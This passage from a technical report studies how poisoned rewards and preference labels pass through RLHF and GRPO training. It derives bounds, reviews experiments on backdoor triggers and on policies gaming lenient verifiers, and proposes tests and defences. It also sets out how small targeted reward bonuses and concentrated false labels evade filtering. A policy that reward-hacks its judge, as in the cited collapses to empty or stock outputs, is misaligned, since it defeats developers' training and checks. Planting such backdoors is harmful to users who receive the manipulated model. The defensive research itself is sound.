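of its probability. The price is that the policy sometimes takes an action it rates as worse.

### The limit with a KL penalty

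The KL penalty smooths the policy in a similar way, and the formula for the optimal policy gives a limit directly. Let π be the optimum without the corruption and π′ the optimum with it. Then

π′(y | x) = π(y | x) · exp(δ(x, y)/β) / E_π[exp(δ(x, y)/β)]

The exponential in the numerator is at most exp(‖δ‖/β). The denominator is an average of terms that are all at least exp(−‖δ‖/β). So no response's probability can grow or shrink by more than a factor of

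exp(2‖δ‖/β)

The same factor limits the change in the odds of any set of responses, such as all those that praise a brand. The corruption moves the most probability when it raises the set's probability from below one half to equally far above it. The increase is then tanh(‖δ‖/2β), where tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. Both limits are derived rather than measured.

| Largest change in any score | β = 0.004 | β = 0.05 | β = 1 |
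|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Factor of 1.65, up to 12% moved | Factor of 1.04, up to 1% moved | Factor of 1.002, up to 0.05% moved |
| 0.01 | Factor of 148, up to 85% moved | Factor of 1.49, up to 10% moved | Factor of 1.02, up to 0.5% moved |
| 0.5 | Factor of about 10¹⁰⁸, almost 100% moved | Factor of 485 million, almost 100% moved | Factor of 2.72, up to 24% moved |

Chu trained MeRLa with β = 0.004 and calls a change of 0.001 from the shaping term negligible. But if that figure is in units of reward, the change could move up to 12% of the policy's probability at this β.

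The earlier example with A and B reaches the limit. With β = 0.004 and a reference policy that favours neither response, the optimal policy without an attack gives B a probability of 8%, because B scores 0.01 less than A. After the attacker adds 0.02 to B's score, B scores 0.01 more than A and its probability is 92%. The expected true reward falls from 0.94 to 0.26. Adding 0.02 to one of two scores has the same effect as raising one by 0.01 and lowering the other by 0.01, so the shift in probability corresponds to the 85% in the table. The KL penalty makes the policy change continuously with the scores instead of jumping from one response to the other, but at this β a small change in the scores still moves the policy a long way.

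A small β also makes rare responses cheap to promote. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain slogan in one response out of a million, and responses with the slogan score g less than the others. The bonus that raises the slogan's probability to one half is

g + β · ln(999,999)

At β = 0.004, the second term is 0.055, about 7% of the standard deviation of Chu's base rewards. At β = 1, it would be 13.8. So when β is small, the attacker mainly has to make up the difference in score, and rarity gives little protection at the optimum.

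A finite training run may end far from that optimum. With groups of eight, a one-in-a-million response appears in about one group out of 125,000, and the algorithm can't directly reinforce a response it never samples. Keyword experiments by Hahm and colleagues suggest how large the difference can be. At a β of 0.05, the formula predicts that their reward model's bonus of about 0.61 would raise the keyword's frequency from 10% to over 99.9%, but in the ordinary Qwen3-4B model the frequency rose to only 21.4%. The comparison is rough because β and the exact bonus may have differed in that run.

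In real training, the policy can also move further than the formula's estimate. Xu points out that sampling and mini-batch updates constantly disturb the policy. Near a tie, this noise alone can lead two runs with the same rewards to different policies.

### Group normalisation hides the size of the corruption

Suppose GRPO samples a group of eight responses that all score 1.00. All the advantages are zero, so the rewards give the policy no reason to change. An attacker now adds 0.01 to one score. The group's mean rises by 0.00125 and its standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.0033. The corrupted response gets an advantage of

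(0.01 − 0.00125) / 0.0033 ≈ 2.65

and the other seven get −0.38. If the attacker adds 10 instead of 0.01, the advantages are exactly the same.

A corruption of 0.01 has almost no effect in a group whose scores already vary. If four responses score 0.2 and four score 1.8, adding 0.01 to one of the lower scores changes its advantage from −1.00 to −0.99. Normalisation therefore magnifies a small corruption most when the reward model gives every response the same score. A learned reward model rarely gives exactly equal scores, but the result is nearly the same if the differences between the uncorrupted scores are much smaller than the corruption.

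Most implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A corruption begins to lose its effect when it shrinks to around the size of this constant. With a constant of 0.0001, a corruption of 0.01 still gives an advantage of 2.57, while one of 0.0001 gives 0.66.

Filtering out tied groups may not help. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all responses have the same reward (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*). If corruption added 0.01 to the reward of one response in a tied group, the group would pass the filter and push the policy towards that response.

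Normalisation also weakens the KL penalty when the scores are close together. GRPO usually divides the rewards by their standard deviation but leaves β unchanged. In the original units of reward, the effective β is then roughly β times the standard deviation. If the rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1, a β of 0.004 acts like 0.0004. A reward change of 0.002 could then multiply a response's probability by 148 instead of 1.65. This is an approximation, because the standard deviation changes as the policy changes.

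### Experiments with imperfect verifiers

The closest measurements of how reward errors affect GRPO come from tasks such as mathematics and programming. In these tasks, a verifier replaces the learned reward model and marks each response correct or incorrect. The verifier can be a set of tests or another model.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a verifier that makes random mistakes. Its true-positive rate is the share of correct responses it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of incorrect responses it accepts. Their result depends on the difference between the two:

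J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

Under group normalisation, the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of incorrect ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore makes correct responses more common if J is positive, while incorrect responses come to dominate if J is negative. If J is zero, training does not consistently favour either.

A verifier that accepts 80% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.5. In the model, training with this verifier eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect one, but takes longer. With a perfect verifier, the share of incorrect responses eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If the verifier also rejects some correct responses, the share falls only in proportion to 1/t. The analysis leaves out the KL penalty and assumes that the policy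 sometimes produces a correct response.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B with GRPO on Python tasks for two epochs and corrupted the rewards at different rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Within a fixed training time, accuracy also depended on which type of error was more common. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

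The pattern of the errors matters too. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. They inverted some test results during training and evaluated the model with the correct tests on 90 other problems. The table gives the best validation reward, which is close to the share of tests passed.

| Errors, at a rate of 10% | Best validation reward |
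|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
| One test, inverted for all responses in a group | 0.893 |
| All tests, inverted for all responses in a group | 0.891 |
| All tests, inverted for single responses | 0.864 |
| Single test results | 0.854 |

Inverting the rewards in a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average signal keeps its direction but falls to 60% of its normal strength (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6). In late evaluations, the model's reward was within one point of the clean run at this rate and about two points lower at 30%. These estimates are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

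Plesner and colleagues also used language models as verifiers. The best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They ran each setting once, and the verifiers made different numbers and kinds of errors.

Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies shows how much tolerance of reward errors can vary between models. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark with rewards inverted for 40% of the questions, and 75.85% with correct rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Another study, which used a KL penalty and a fixed number of epochs, found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors. A developer therefore can't assume that an error rate that is safe for one model is safe for another.

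### Why tolerance of random errors does not protect against an attack

An attacker's errors all push the reward in the same direction, so they can add up to more than larger random errors, which partly cancel out. Suppose a response's reward is randomly 0.5 too high or too low each time the response appears, and an attacker also adds 0.05 every time. After 1,000 appearances, the random errors typically sum to about plus or minus 16, while the attacker's additions sum to 50. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a prompt came up again, and they state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots in a verifier.

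A policy can also learn to produce the responses that an attacker has made the reward model score highly. For example, suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts any response containing a certain phrase. At first, 1% of responses contain the phrase, all of them wrong, and 70% of the rest are correct. The verifier accepts all the correct responses and about 3% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.97 and the verifier looks excellent.

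But a response with the phrase always earns the reward, while other responses earn it 70% of the time, so training makes the phrase more common. By the time 99% of responses contain it, the verifier accepts 99.7% of wrong responses, J has fallen to 0.003, and fewer than 1% of responses are correct. The policy got worse even though J stayed positive. The simple model in *Rate or Fate?* does not predict this because it gives all wrong responses the same chance of acceptance.

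Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues that show the same process in arithmetic tasks. When the verifier accepted any response containing the trigger "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in a clean run. When the trigger was instead opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because its advantage over honest answers was too small. The damage generally tracked the extra reward for using the trigger multiplied by how often the policy used it at the start. An auditor can estimate both quantities from samples before training.

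This also happens without a planted trigger. In one study in the review, the language model judging the answers tended to accept typical opening phrases, and eventually 94.26% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty outputs that the judge accepted.

According to Gupta and Joshi, errors tied to particular inputs are less destructive because the policy cannot trigger them. They reduce accuracy gradually or stay bounded. This fits the earlier limit on the average loss from corrupted prompts.

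In RLHF, even random mistakes in the preference labels can become persistent errors in the reward, because the reward model learns from the labels once and then gives the same response the same wrong score throughout training. Randomly flipped labels therefore differ from the random verifier errors in these experiments. This persistence may help explain why random flips in the RankPoison experiment nearly doubled the share of harmful answers. The review mostly excludes learned preference models, so its findings are only indirect evidence for RLHF.

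### Hard and soft selection

A reward model can also steer a language model without any training, by choosing between possible continuations as the model writes. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model proposes seven continuations at each step and several reward models score them. The paper proves a limit on how much corrupting the scores can change the choice.

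With hard selection, the system always takes the continuation with the highest score. If the two best scores differ by g, any corruption slightly larger than g/2 can change the choice with certainty. With soft selection, the system compares every pair of continuations, adds up the results into ratings, and then chooses at random with higher probabilities for higher ratings. A corruption can then move at most

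2(N − 1) · L · ‖δ‖ / (T · s)

of the probability. N is the number of continuations, L is the steepest slope of the function that compares two scores, and T is the temperature of the random choice. The scale s depends on the two smallest uncertainty estimates among the continuations.

Suppose two continuations score 1.00 and 0.99, L is 0.25, and T and s are both 1. A corruption of 0.006 can completely reverse the choice under hard selection, but it moves at most 0.3% of the probability under soft selection.

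The theorem applies to the scores that enter the comparison, which in the actual system have already gone through a normalisation like GRPO's. This normalisation can magnify a small corruption. Before it, the honesty scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.0008 within a batch of continuations. An attacker who added 0.001 to one score would change it by more than that standard deviation, so the δ in the theorem could be large even if the attacker's change was tiny.

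Soft selection prevents any one continuation, whether poisoned or excellent, from dominating a single step. With the settings Karmakar and colleagues report, the system would choose a continuation that scores as far above six equally scored rivals as normalisation allows about 32% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. This estimate uses their selection formula without its uncertainty penalty.

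Karmakar and colleagues used 125 prompts about harmlessness to compare the system with a version that decides each pairwise comparison deterministically. The toxicity score from a judge model fell from 0.089 to 0.047. They consider this consistent with the theorem, but note that some of the reduction may come from evasive answers. They did not test the system with a planted corruption.

Shuffling the uncertainty estimates among the continuations made almost no difference to the results. The estimates therefore gave the system little information about which scores were wrong, so they would probably not identify a poisoned one.

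The theorem covers a single choice by a fixed model. In reinforcement learning, each update changes which responses the policy samples next, so a small shift can grow over many updates. The KL-penalised optimum is also a soft choice, with β as the temperature, but at β = 0.004 it is close to a hard choice unless the scores are nearly equal.

### Training speed and a fixed budget

Shaping that speeds up learning can leave a poisoned run worse off at a fixed step. In Chu's training curves, MeRLa reached 90% of its final reward within 150 steps, compared with 250 for DAPO and more than 350 for PPO. Chu did not train on a corrupted reward, so it is an inference that the policy would learn one equally quickly.

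To estimate roughly how far the policy could move, suppose the reward in each run approaches its final value exponentially and PPO needs exactly 350 steps to reach 90% of that value.

| Steps | MeRLa | DAPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90% | 75% | 63% |
| 250 | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

The percentages are shares of each method's own final reward. MeRLa's final reward was higher, and part of it may come from the shaping term. The comparison lacks a curve for GRPO without shaping, so it can't separate the effect of shaping from that of the algorithm. A fast rise in total reward also doesn't show that the policy learns the corrupted part equally fast.

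If the inference holds, faster learning does the most extra damage in short runs. By step 500, all three methods would have learned almost all the reward they were going to learn, including any corrupted part learned at the same rate.

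## Test the pipeline with a planted corruption

The formulas describe a policy at its optimum, which real runs may not reach. To find out how shaping affects an attack in practice, a developer has to train policies on a corrupted reward, with and without shaping, and compare them. The developer can use the formulas to predict the results. A limited search of preprints in October 2026 found no published experiment that makes this comparison with a poisoned base reward model.

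### A harmless marker as the target

The planted behaviour should be harmless and easy to count, such as ending a response with a fixed phrase. Hahm and colleagues used the word "AI" as a marker, and Baumgärtner and colleagues used the names of real companies and groups. The reference policy should already write the marker occasionally, say in 1% of responses, so that training can reinforce it.

The simplest way to corrupt the reward is to add a bonus in the code whenever the prompt contains a chosen trigger and the response contains the marker. The developer then knows δ exactly. In a second round, the developer could poison the preference data and retrain the reward model. This is closer to a real attack, but the developer has to measure δ.

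If the bonus is so large that the marker reaches 100% in every corrupted run, the runs can't show any difference between shaping methods. A rate near 50% without shaping leaves room for shaping to raise or lower it. At the optimum, the bonus that raises the marker from 1% to 50% is β · ln 99, which is 0.23 for β = 0.05 and 0.018 for Chu's β of 0.004. The developer should adjust the bonus after a short pilot run.

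The experiment pairs a clean and a corrupted base reward with each of four shaping conditions: none, policy-invariant, learned and bounded. The learned term needs three corrupted versions, which brings the total to ten combinations, because the attack can come before or after the developer fits Φ and can also poison the labels. PPO suits the experiment better than GRPO because GRPO's group normalisation cancels a policy-invariant term that adds the same total to every response.

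After training, the developer gives each policy the same held-out prompts, once with the trigger and once without, and counts how often the marker appears. The rate without the trigger shows whether the effect has spread to ordinary prompts. A judge that shares no training data with the base reward model then scores the quality of the responses. The developer should delete the marker before the judge reads a response, because the marker can affect the score, as Hahm and colleagues' keyword did with GPT-4.1.

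### The attack's effect with and without shaping

Let m be the marker's rate on triggered prompts. The key contrast is the attack's effect with shaping minus its effect without:

C = [m(corrupted, shaped) − m(clean, shaped)] − [m(corrupted, unshaped) − m(clean, unshaped)]

A positive C means that shaping adds to the attack, and a negative C means that it removes part of it. The clean runs matter because shaping can change the marker's rate by itself. Suppose an experiment gave these results:

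| | Clean base reward | Corrupted base reward | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 1% | 50% | 49 points |
| Learned shaping | 12% | 56% | 44 points |

Shaping raised the marker's rate by 6 points in the corrupted runs and by 11 points in the runs without an attack, so C is −5 points. Comparing only the corrupted runs would make it look as if shaping had made the attack worse.

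The percentages also understate how much shaping weakened the attack. At the optimum, a given bonus multiplies the marker's odds by the same factor whatever the marker's starting rate. The attack multiplied the odds by 99 without shaping and by 9.3 with it, and a factor of 9.3 corresponds to about half the original bonus. The developer should report both the marker's rate, which is what users see, and the change in its odds, which measures how much of the corruption reached the policy.

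The next table gives the predicted results for a bonus of 0.23 and a β of 0.05. They were derived by assuming that the marker has no effect on quality, the reward model has no errors other than the planted corruption, the learned Φ can take any form, and PAR's reference responses don't contain the marker. With a clean base reward and clean labels, the predicted rate is 1% for every kind of shaping.

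| Shaping | Marker's rate under attack | C, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | n/a |
| Policy-invariant | 50% | 0 |
| Learned on clean labels, before the attack | 50% | 0 |
| Learned on clean labels, after the attack | 1% | −49 |
| Learned on poisoned labels, before the attack on the base reward | 99% | +49 |
| Bounded (PAR), same β | 3% | −47 |
| Bounded (PAR), β divided by 4 | 49.5% | −0.5 |

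The predictions for learned shaping range from complete removal of the attack to almost complete success for the attacker, so testing only one of the three versions could be very misleading about the other two.

### Equal steps and equal KL divergence

PAR appears to remove nearly all of the attack's effect when β stays the same. But its sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 at the centre, so it shrinks small genuine differences in score about as much as it shrinks the bonus. Unshaped training with β raised from 0.05 to 0.2 would also give a marker rate of 3%. A developer who compared the methods only at the same β could credit PAR with protection that a stronger KL penalty would also provide.

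The developer can avoid this mistake by saving checkpoints throughout each run and comparing those with equal KL divergence from the reference policy. Learning the marker also increases KL divergence, which complicates the comparison. If the attack uses a trigger, the developer can match checkpoints by their divergence on prompts without the trigger, then compare how often the marker appears on prompts with it. If the attack has no trigger, it helps to also compare the policies at equal judged quality.

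The developer also needs a comparison at equal steps, because a training schedule often fixes the number of steps in advance. The result can depend heavily on which step the developer chooses. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) found this in the closest published experiment, *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses, and the reward for each token is the log of a teacher model's probability for it minus the log of the student's. The teacher in this experiment refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, which appeared in a small share of the training prompts.

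A student with 3 billion parameters was trained on only ten triggered prompts and 1,000 clean ones. After eight epochs, it gave almost no harmful answers to triggered requests, so a test that stopped there would have missed the attack. After 16 epochs, it gave harmful answers to 67% of triggered requests.

Luo and colleagues also clipped the reward for each token to between −τ and τ, a form of bounded shaping. In several settings, this kept the rate of harmful answers low for longer than the same training without clipping. In others the benefit was smaller, and in at least one the gap narrowed as training continued. They conclude that clipping delays the transfer of the backdoor but does not reliably prevent it. The contrast C could therefore be strongly negative at one checkpoint and close to zero at a later one.

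This experiment is close to the test a developer needs, because it trains policies on a malicious reward with and without a bound. But the reward comes from a teacher's probabilities instead of a model of human preferences. All the runs in the clipping comparison also used a backdoored teacher, so they don't show what clipping does to a clean reward.

### How many prompts and training runs

The contrast combines four measured rates, and each adds its own sampling error. If every rate is near 50% and each combination uses n independent prompts, the variance of C is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n, or 1/n. To detect a contrast of 5 points at 5% significance with 80% power, the developer needs

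n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² = 3,136 prompts per combination

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. A simple comparison of two rates would need half as many prompts per combination. Several responses to the same prompt don't count as independent prompts, because they tend to be similar.

Using the same prompts in every combination can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the outcomes for a prompt have a correlation of 0.5 across combinations, 1,568 prompts are enough. Testing all five contrasts from the ten combinations, with the 5% significance level divided equally among them, raises the requirement to about 4,700 independent prompts.

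Results for policy-invariant shaping have to be interpreted differently, because the predicted contrast is zero and failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none. With 3,136 prompts per combination, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would still be compatible with an effect of 3 points.

These figures account only for variation from the choice of prompts, but training runs with different random seeds can also produce different policies. Suppose the marker's rate has a standard deviation of 3 points between such runs. With three runs per combination, the number Chu used for MeRLa, the experiment could reliably detect only contrasts of about 10 points or more, however many prompts it used. Detecting a 5-point contrast would take at least 12 runs per combination, or 120 in all.

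A standard deviation of 3 points may be too low. In Luo and colleagues' example with ten triggered prompts, the rate of harmful answers rose by an average of more than 8 points per epoch between epochs 8 and 16. Two runs that learned the same behaviour one epoch apart could therefore differ by 8 points at the same checkpoint. A developer with a limited budget should run fewer combinations more times before adding more prompts.

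### Random noise is a much easier test

To test their Stackelberg shaping, Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward that guided a model's choice of tokens, then scored the finished responses with the original reward. They didn't train a policy on the noisy reward. The table combines their results for Qwen3-8B with and without noise. Higher scores are better.

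| Prompts | Unshaped, original → noisy | Shaped, original → noisy | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.23 → 3.14 | 3.33 → 3.31 | +0.07 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 3.26 → 3.31 | 3.40 → 3.40 | −0.05 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method is robust, because its scores barely changed with noise and stayed above those of the unshaped method. Comparing how much each method's scores changed gives weaker support. On the HH-RLHF prompts, noise lowered the unshaped method's score by 0.09 and the shaped method's by 0.02, so shaping seems to have prevented most of the damage. On the Stanford prompts, the unshaped method scored 0.05 higher with noise than without it. There is no obvious reason why noise should improve a response, so this increase may be chance. The 0.07 benefit of shaping on the HH-RLHF prompts could be chance too, and Wang and colleagues report no error bars for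 this test.

They explain the robustness by the sigmoid's shape, which shrinks small differences far from the threshold. An attacker can instead target scores near the threshold, where small differences grow. With a threshold of 3, B = 10 and κ = 2, one of the settings Wang and colleagues used, the gap of 0.1 between scores of 0.9 and 1 shrinks to 0.03, but the same gap between 2.95 and 3.05 grows to 0.50.

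Noise drawn afresh each time also averages out during training, as random verifier errors do, but the marker bonus of 0.23 does not. When 1% of responses to triggered prompts contain the marker, the bonus has a standard deviation of only 0.023 across those responses, more than 40 times smaller than that of the noise. Yet at the optimum it raises the marker's rate from 1% to 50%. Runs with random noise can serve as a control, but they can't replace runs with a planted bonus.

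*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) did plant a pattern. It calibrates a reward by replacing each score with the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. To study reward hacking, it puts marker phrases in preferred responses and compares the calibrated reward with the uncalibrated one. This tests a corrupted reward with and without a bounded transformation, but it measures the reward model's accuracy, not the behaviour of a trained policy. Like PAR, exact calibration can shrink the lead that a corrupted reward gives a worse response, but it can't reverse it.

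### Ordinary checks can miss a triggered attack

Chu checked whether MeRLa's policies had learned to exploit the reward. The policies' responses had 23% more n-gram diversity, meaning they repeated short word sequences less often. Scores from GPT-4 as a judge improved on every dimension, including gains of 4% for honesty and 9% for safety. These are reasonable checks for a policy that has collapsed into repetitive or obviously bad text. But Chu used them on policies trained with an unpoisoned reward, so there was no planted attack for the checks to detect.

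With a triggered attack, the test prompts may never activate the bad behaviour. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random set of 1,000 test prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none. Even if the trigger appears in 1% of the test prompts and the judge scores each affected response three points lower on a ten-point scale, the average score falls by only 0.03, which a general improvement from training could easily hide.

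The diversity check has the same weakness. If responses are 300 words long and 1% of them contain a ten-word marker, the marker makes up only one in 3,000 of all the words. An attacker could also choose a behaviour with no fixed wording, such as a favourable opinion of a company, which wouldn't create repeated phrases.

In Luo and colleagues' experiments with 3% of the training prompts poisoned, student models with 3 and 7 billion parameters gave harmful answers to about 67% and 50% of requests containing the trigger. Without the trigger, both models gave harmful answers to less than 5% of the same kinds of request, which was lower than before training. A developer who tested only requests without the trigger would have wrongly concluded that training had made both models safer.

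A developer who plants the corruption knows the trigger and can measure its effect directly. The test shows how well an attack would pass through the pipeline, but not whether a real attacker has already planted a different trigger.

### Stress tests of the reward model

Researchers can stress-test a reward model for suspicious behaviour before training any policy on it. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changes the inputs to a reward model in ways that should not affect which of two responses it prefers. The 28 transformations include paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and harmless comments in code. The paper applies them to RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs in which the better response is known, and measures how much accuracy falls.

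The accuracy of ten leading reward models and GPT-4o dropped substantially across model types and sizes, in many cases below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solutions put their answers in a box and the wrong ones put them under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had partly learned to reward the format.

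This is useful for an audit because a trigger is also a change in wording that affects the score when it shouldn't. But the usual measure, ranking accuracy, can miss a planted bonus. Most transformations in *reWordBench* change both responses in a pair, and adding the same bonus to both scores doesn't change their ranking. If a good response scores 3 and a bad one 1, adding a marker worth 5 to both gives 8 and 6, and accuracy stays the same. Adding the marker only to the bad response gives 3 and 6, which reverses the preference. An auditor should therefore change one response at a time and record the scores as well as the ranking. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations changed the scores drastically but barely changed accuracy.

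Ordinary reward models are already this unstable, so a large change in score does not prove an attack. The auditor still has to compare the scores with those of a trusted copy. A planted bonus would be easier to notice in a more stable reward model. Wu and colleagues trained one to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat, the transformations lowered its accuracy by 7.9 points, compared with 15.3 for a standard model, but its accuracy on the original pairs was lower (90.5% versus 93.6%).

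The larger limitation is that people chose the 28 transformations in advance, so they probably do not include an unknown trigger. Wu and colleagues expect that transformations learned for a particular model would do more damage. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for failures by training a policy to write poor responses that score highly. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for signs of instability inside the reward model. Its detector works on some kinds of change that were absent from its calibration data, but the paper leaves detection without any prior examples to future work. Neither method is likely to find a bonus that depends on a rare phrase in the prompt unless the test prompts include that phrase or a similar one.

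## Choose a defence whose guarantee survives

A developer can plant a corruption to measure how much of an attack reaches the policy, but needs a defence to reduce that amount. Every defence with a proof relies on an assumption about the attacker. The developer may have to know what share of the comparisons is false, how far the reward could have moved, which policy the attacker wanted, or which feature the attacker rewarded. Shaping can undermine a defence even when its assumption is correct, so the developer has to check both the assumption and the effect of shaping.

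### A known share of false comparisons

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a developer knows at most a share q of the preference data is false, but not which comparisons are. The attacker can see the whole dataset and rewrite both the labels and the responses in that share. The method fits a reward model, sets aside the share q of comparisons that fit it worst, refits on the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. If the data cover only some of the possible responses, the method also collects all reward functions that explain the data almost as well as the fitted one, then looks for the policy whose worst score over that collection is highest, a step researchers call pessimism.

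The proven limit on the loss depends on what the comparisons cover. The last column of the table shows how much the limit would shrink if q fell from 1.6% to 0.1% with everything else unchanged.

| What the comparisons must cover | How the limit grows with q | Effect of the fall in q |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in which responses can differ | q · exp(√ln(1/q)), almost in proportion to q | About 9 times smaller |
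| The directions that separate the desired policy from a comparison policy | q^(1/4) | 2 times smaller |
| The desired policy's average features, in a stricter sense | √q | 4 times smaller |

The guarantees also require a great deal of data. For single responses in the second case, the number of comparisons required is on the order of d⁵/q³, where d is the number of features. With ten features and q at 1%, that is roughly 100 billion. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language models to future work.

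Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, improve the rate in the second case from q^(1/4) to √q, but only against attackers who change labels and not responses. They also report that an error in an earlier version of Mandal and colleagues' proof hid a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The 2026 revision includes an exponential factor, but that factor depends on the length of the feature vectors, so the revision may not fully answer the objection.

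#### From reward error to lost reward

For a linear reward model, an error in the weights leads directly to a limit on the loss. Let Δ be the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. If every feature vector has a length of at most 1, no score can be wrong by more than Δ. Zhou and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest estimated reward then loses at most 2Δ. This is the same factor of 2 as in the loss bound derived earlier. Because Δ includes both honest error and corruption, it can replace both in that bound, which becomes

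2(Δ + α‖ρ‖)

If the comparisons cover every direction, Zhou and colleagues show that, with probability 1 − p,

Δ ≤ [C / (gξ)] · [q + c · √(ln(1/p)/n)]

Here n is the number of comparisons, ξ measures coverage, C is a fixed constant, and c is 1 unless the labels carry deliberate noise for privacy. The factor g is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the largest possible gap between two scores. When one response is far better, almost every label favours it, so the labels contain little information about the exact gap. Dividing by g multiplies the limit by 5 if the largest gap is 1, and by 150 if the largest gap is 5.

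More data shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first, so it cannot remove the effect of the corruption. The coverage factor matters even more. With feature vectors of length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d. If a reward model's final layer has 4,096 features, and the largest gap and C are both 1, corrupting 1% of the labels puts the limit on the loss above 400, although the policy can lose at most 1. For the limit to fall below 1, at most two labels in 100,000 could be false.

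The same formula is more useful for a small model. If a developer combines five fixed scores, such as relevance and politeness, and learns only their weights, ξ can be as high as 0.2. At that value, 1% false labels contribute about 0.5. A developer who wants a provable limit therefore has a reason to keep the learned part of the reward small.

Without the privacy noise, Zhou and colleagues' estimator is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting with a cap on the weights. Their result therefore describes how much corruption the usual procedure tolerates and requires no new algorithm.

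#### Corrections that magnify false labels

Some developers randomise labels to protect annotators' privacy. At a privacy setting of 1, each label has a 73% chance of staying the same and otherwise flips. The estimator corrects for this known noise by multiplying the difference between the two labels by 2.16.

The correction does not weaken the guarantee if the attacker acts before the randomisation, because the noise dilutes false and genuine labels equally and the correction restores both. If the attacker acts afterwards, the false labels reach the estimator undiluted and the correction more than doubles their influence. Zhou and colleagues prove that the limits differ between the two cases, and report that experiments on GPT2-large, a small language model, agree with this result.

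The result also matters to developers who don't use privacy noise, because correcting for random annotator mistakes at a known rate is mathematically the same operation. If the assumed mistake rate is 10%, the correction gives every label 1.25 times its usual influence, including labels an attacker chose.

#### Treating false labels as outliers

A developer who doesn't know q can identify suspicious labels while fitting the reward model. R³M, the method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024), adds a separate correction to each comparison's score gap. A penalty λ on the corrections keeps most of them at zero. The method alternates between updating the corrections and updating the reward model.

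R³M's corrections cap each label's weight in the reward model's training at λ. In the earlier example with a score gap of 2, the correct label had a weight of 0.12 and the flipped one had a weight of 0.88. With λ = 0.1, both have a weight of 0.1.

The cap works well if false labels are in the minority on every kind of comparison. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses, and 60 prefer the first. Ordinary fitting gives a score gap of 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% preference. R³M with λ = 0.1 gives a gap of 2.64, or a 93% preference. This result is calculated from the published formula, not measured in an experiment. The larger gap is an improvement if the 40 labels favouring the second response were false. If all the labels were honest, R³M exaggerates a narrow preference, and if the 60 labels favouring the first response were false, it strengthens the attack.

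The guarantee in the paper covers a simplified setting with a separate reward for each combination of prompt and response. It limits the average squared error of the score gaps to the order of

(s + number of rewards) / n

where s is the number of corrupted labels. With 1,000 separate rewards and 100,000 comparisons, up to about 1,000 false labels leave the error at the same order as clean data would. This requires the disturbance to each label and the size of the rewards to stay within fixed limits.

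However, the theorem does not show that R³M is better than ordinary fitting. The theorem sets λ to 1/n in an objective that averages the loss over n comparisons but doesn't average the penalty. Raising any correction above zero then increases the penalty by more than it can reduce the loss, so all the corrections stay at zero and the method reduces to ordinary fitting. The evidence for R³M comes from experiments, in which Bukharin and colleagues report better results than standard RLHF on three simulated robots under three kinds of label noise. A version built on DPO also beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarisation, with Llama-2 7B as the policy and Claude 3 as the judge. The noise in these tests did not promote a target chosen by an attacker.

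#### False comparisons that agree with each other

Trimming and outlier correction are both weak against a concentrated attack. Suppose 500 false pairs all favour responses containing a rare phrase that appears in no honest pair. The reward model can fit all 500 by giving the phrase a bonus, without fitting any honest pair less well. The false pairs then no longer look unusual, so trimming instead removes honest pairs on which annotators disagreed.

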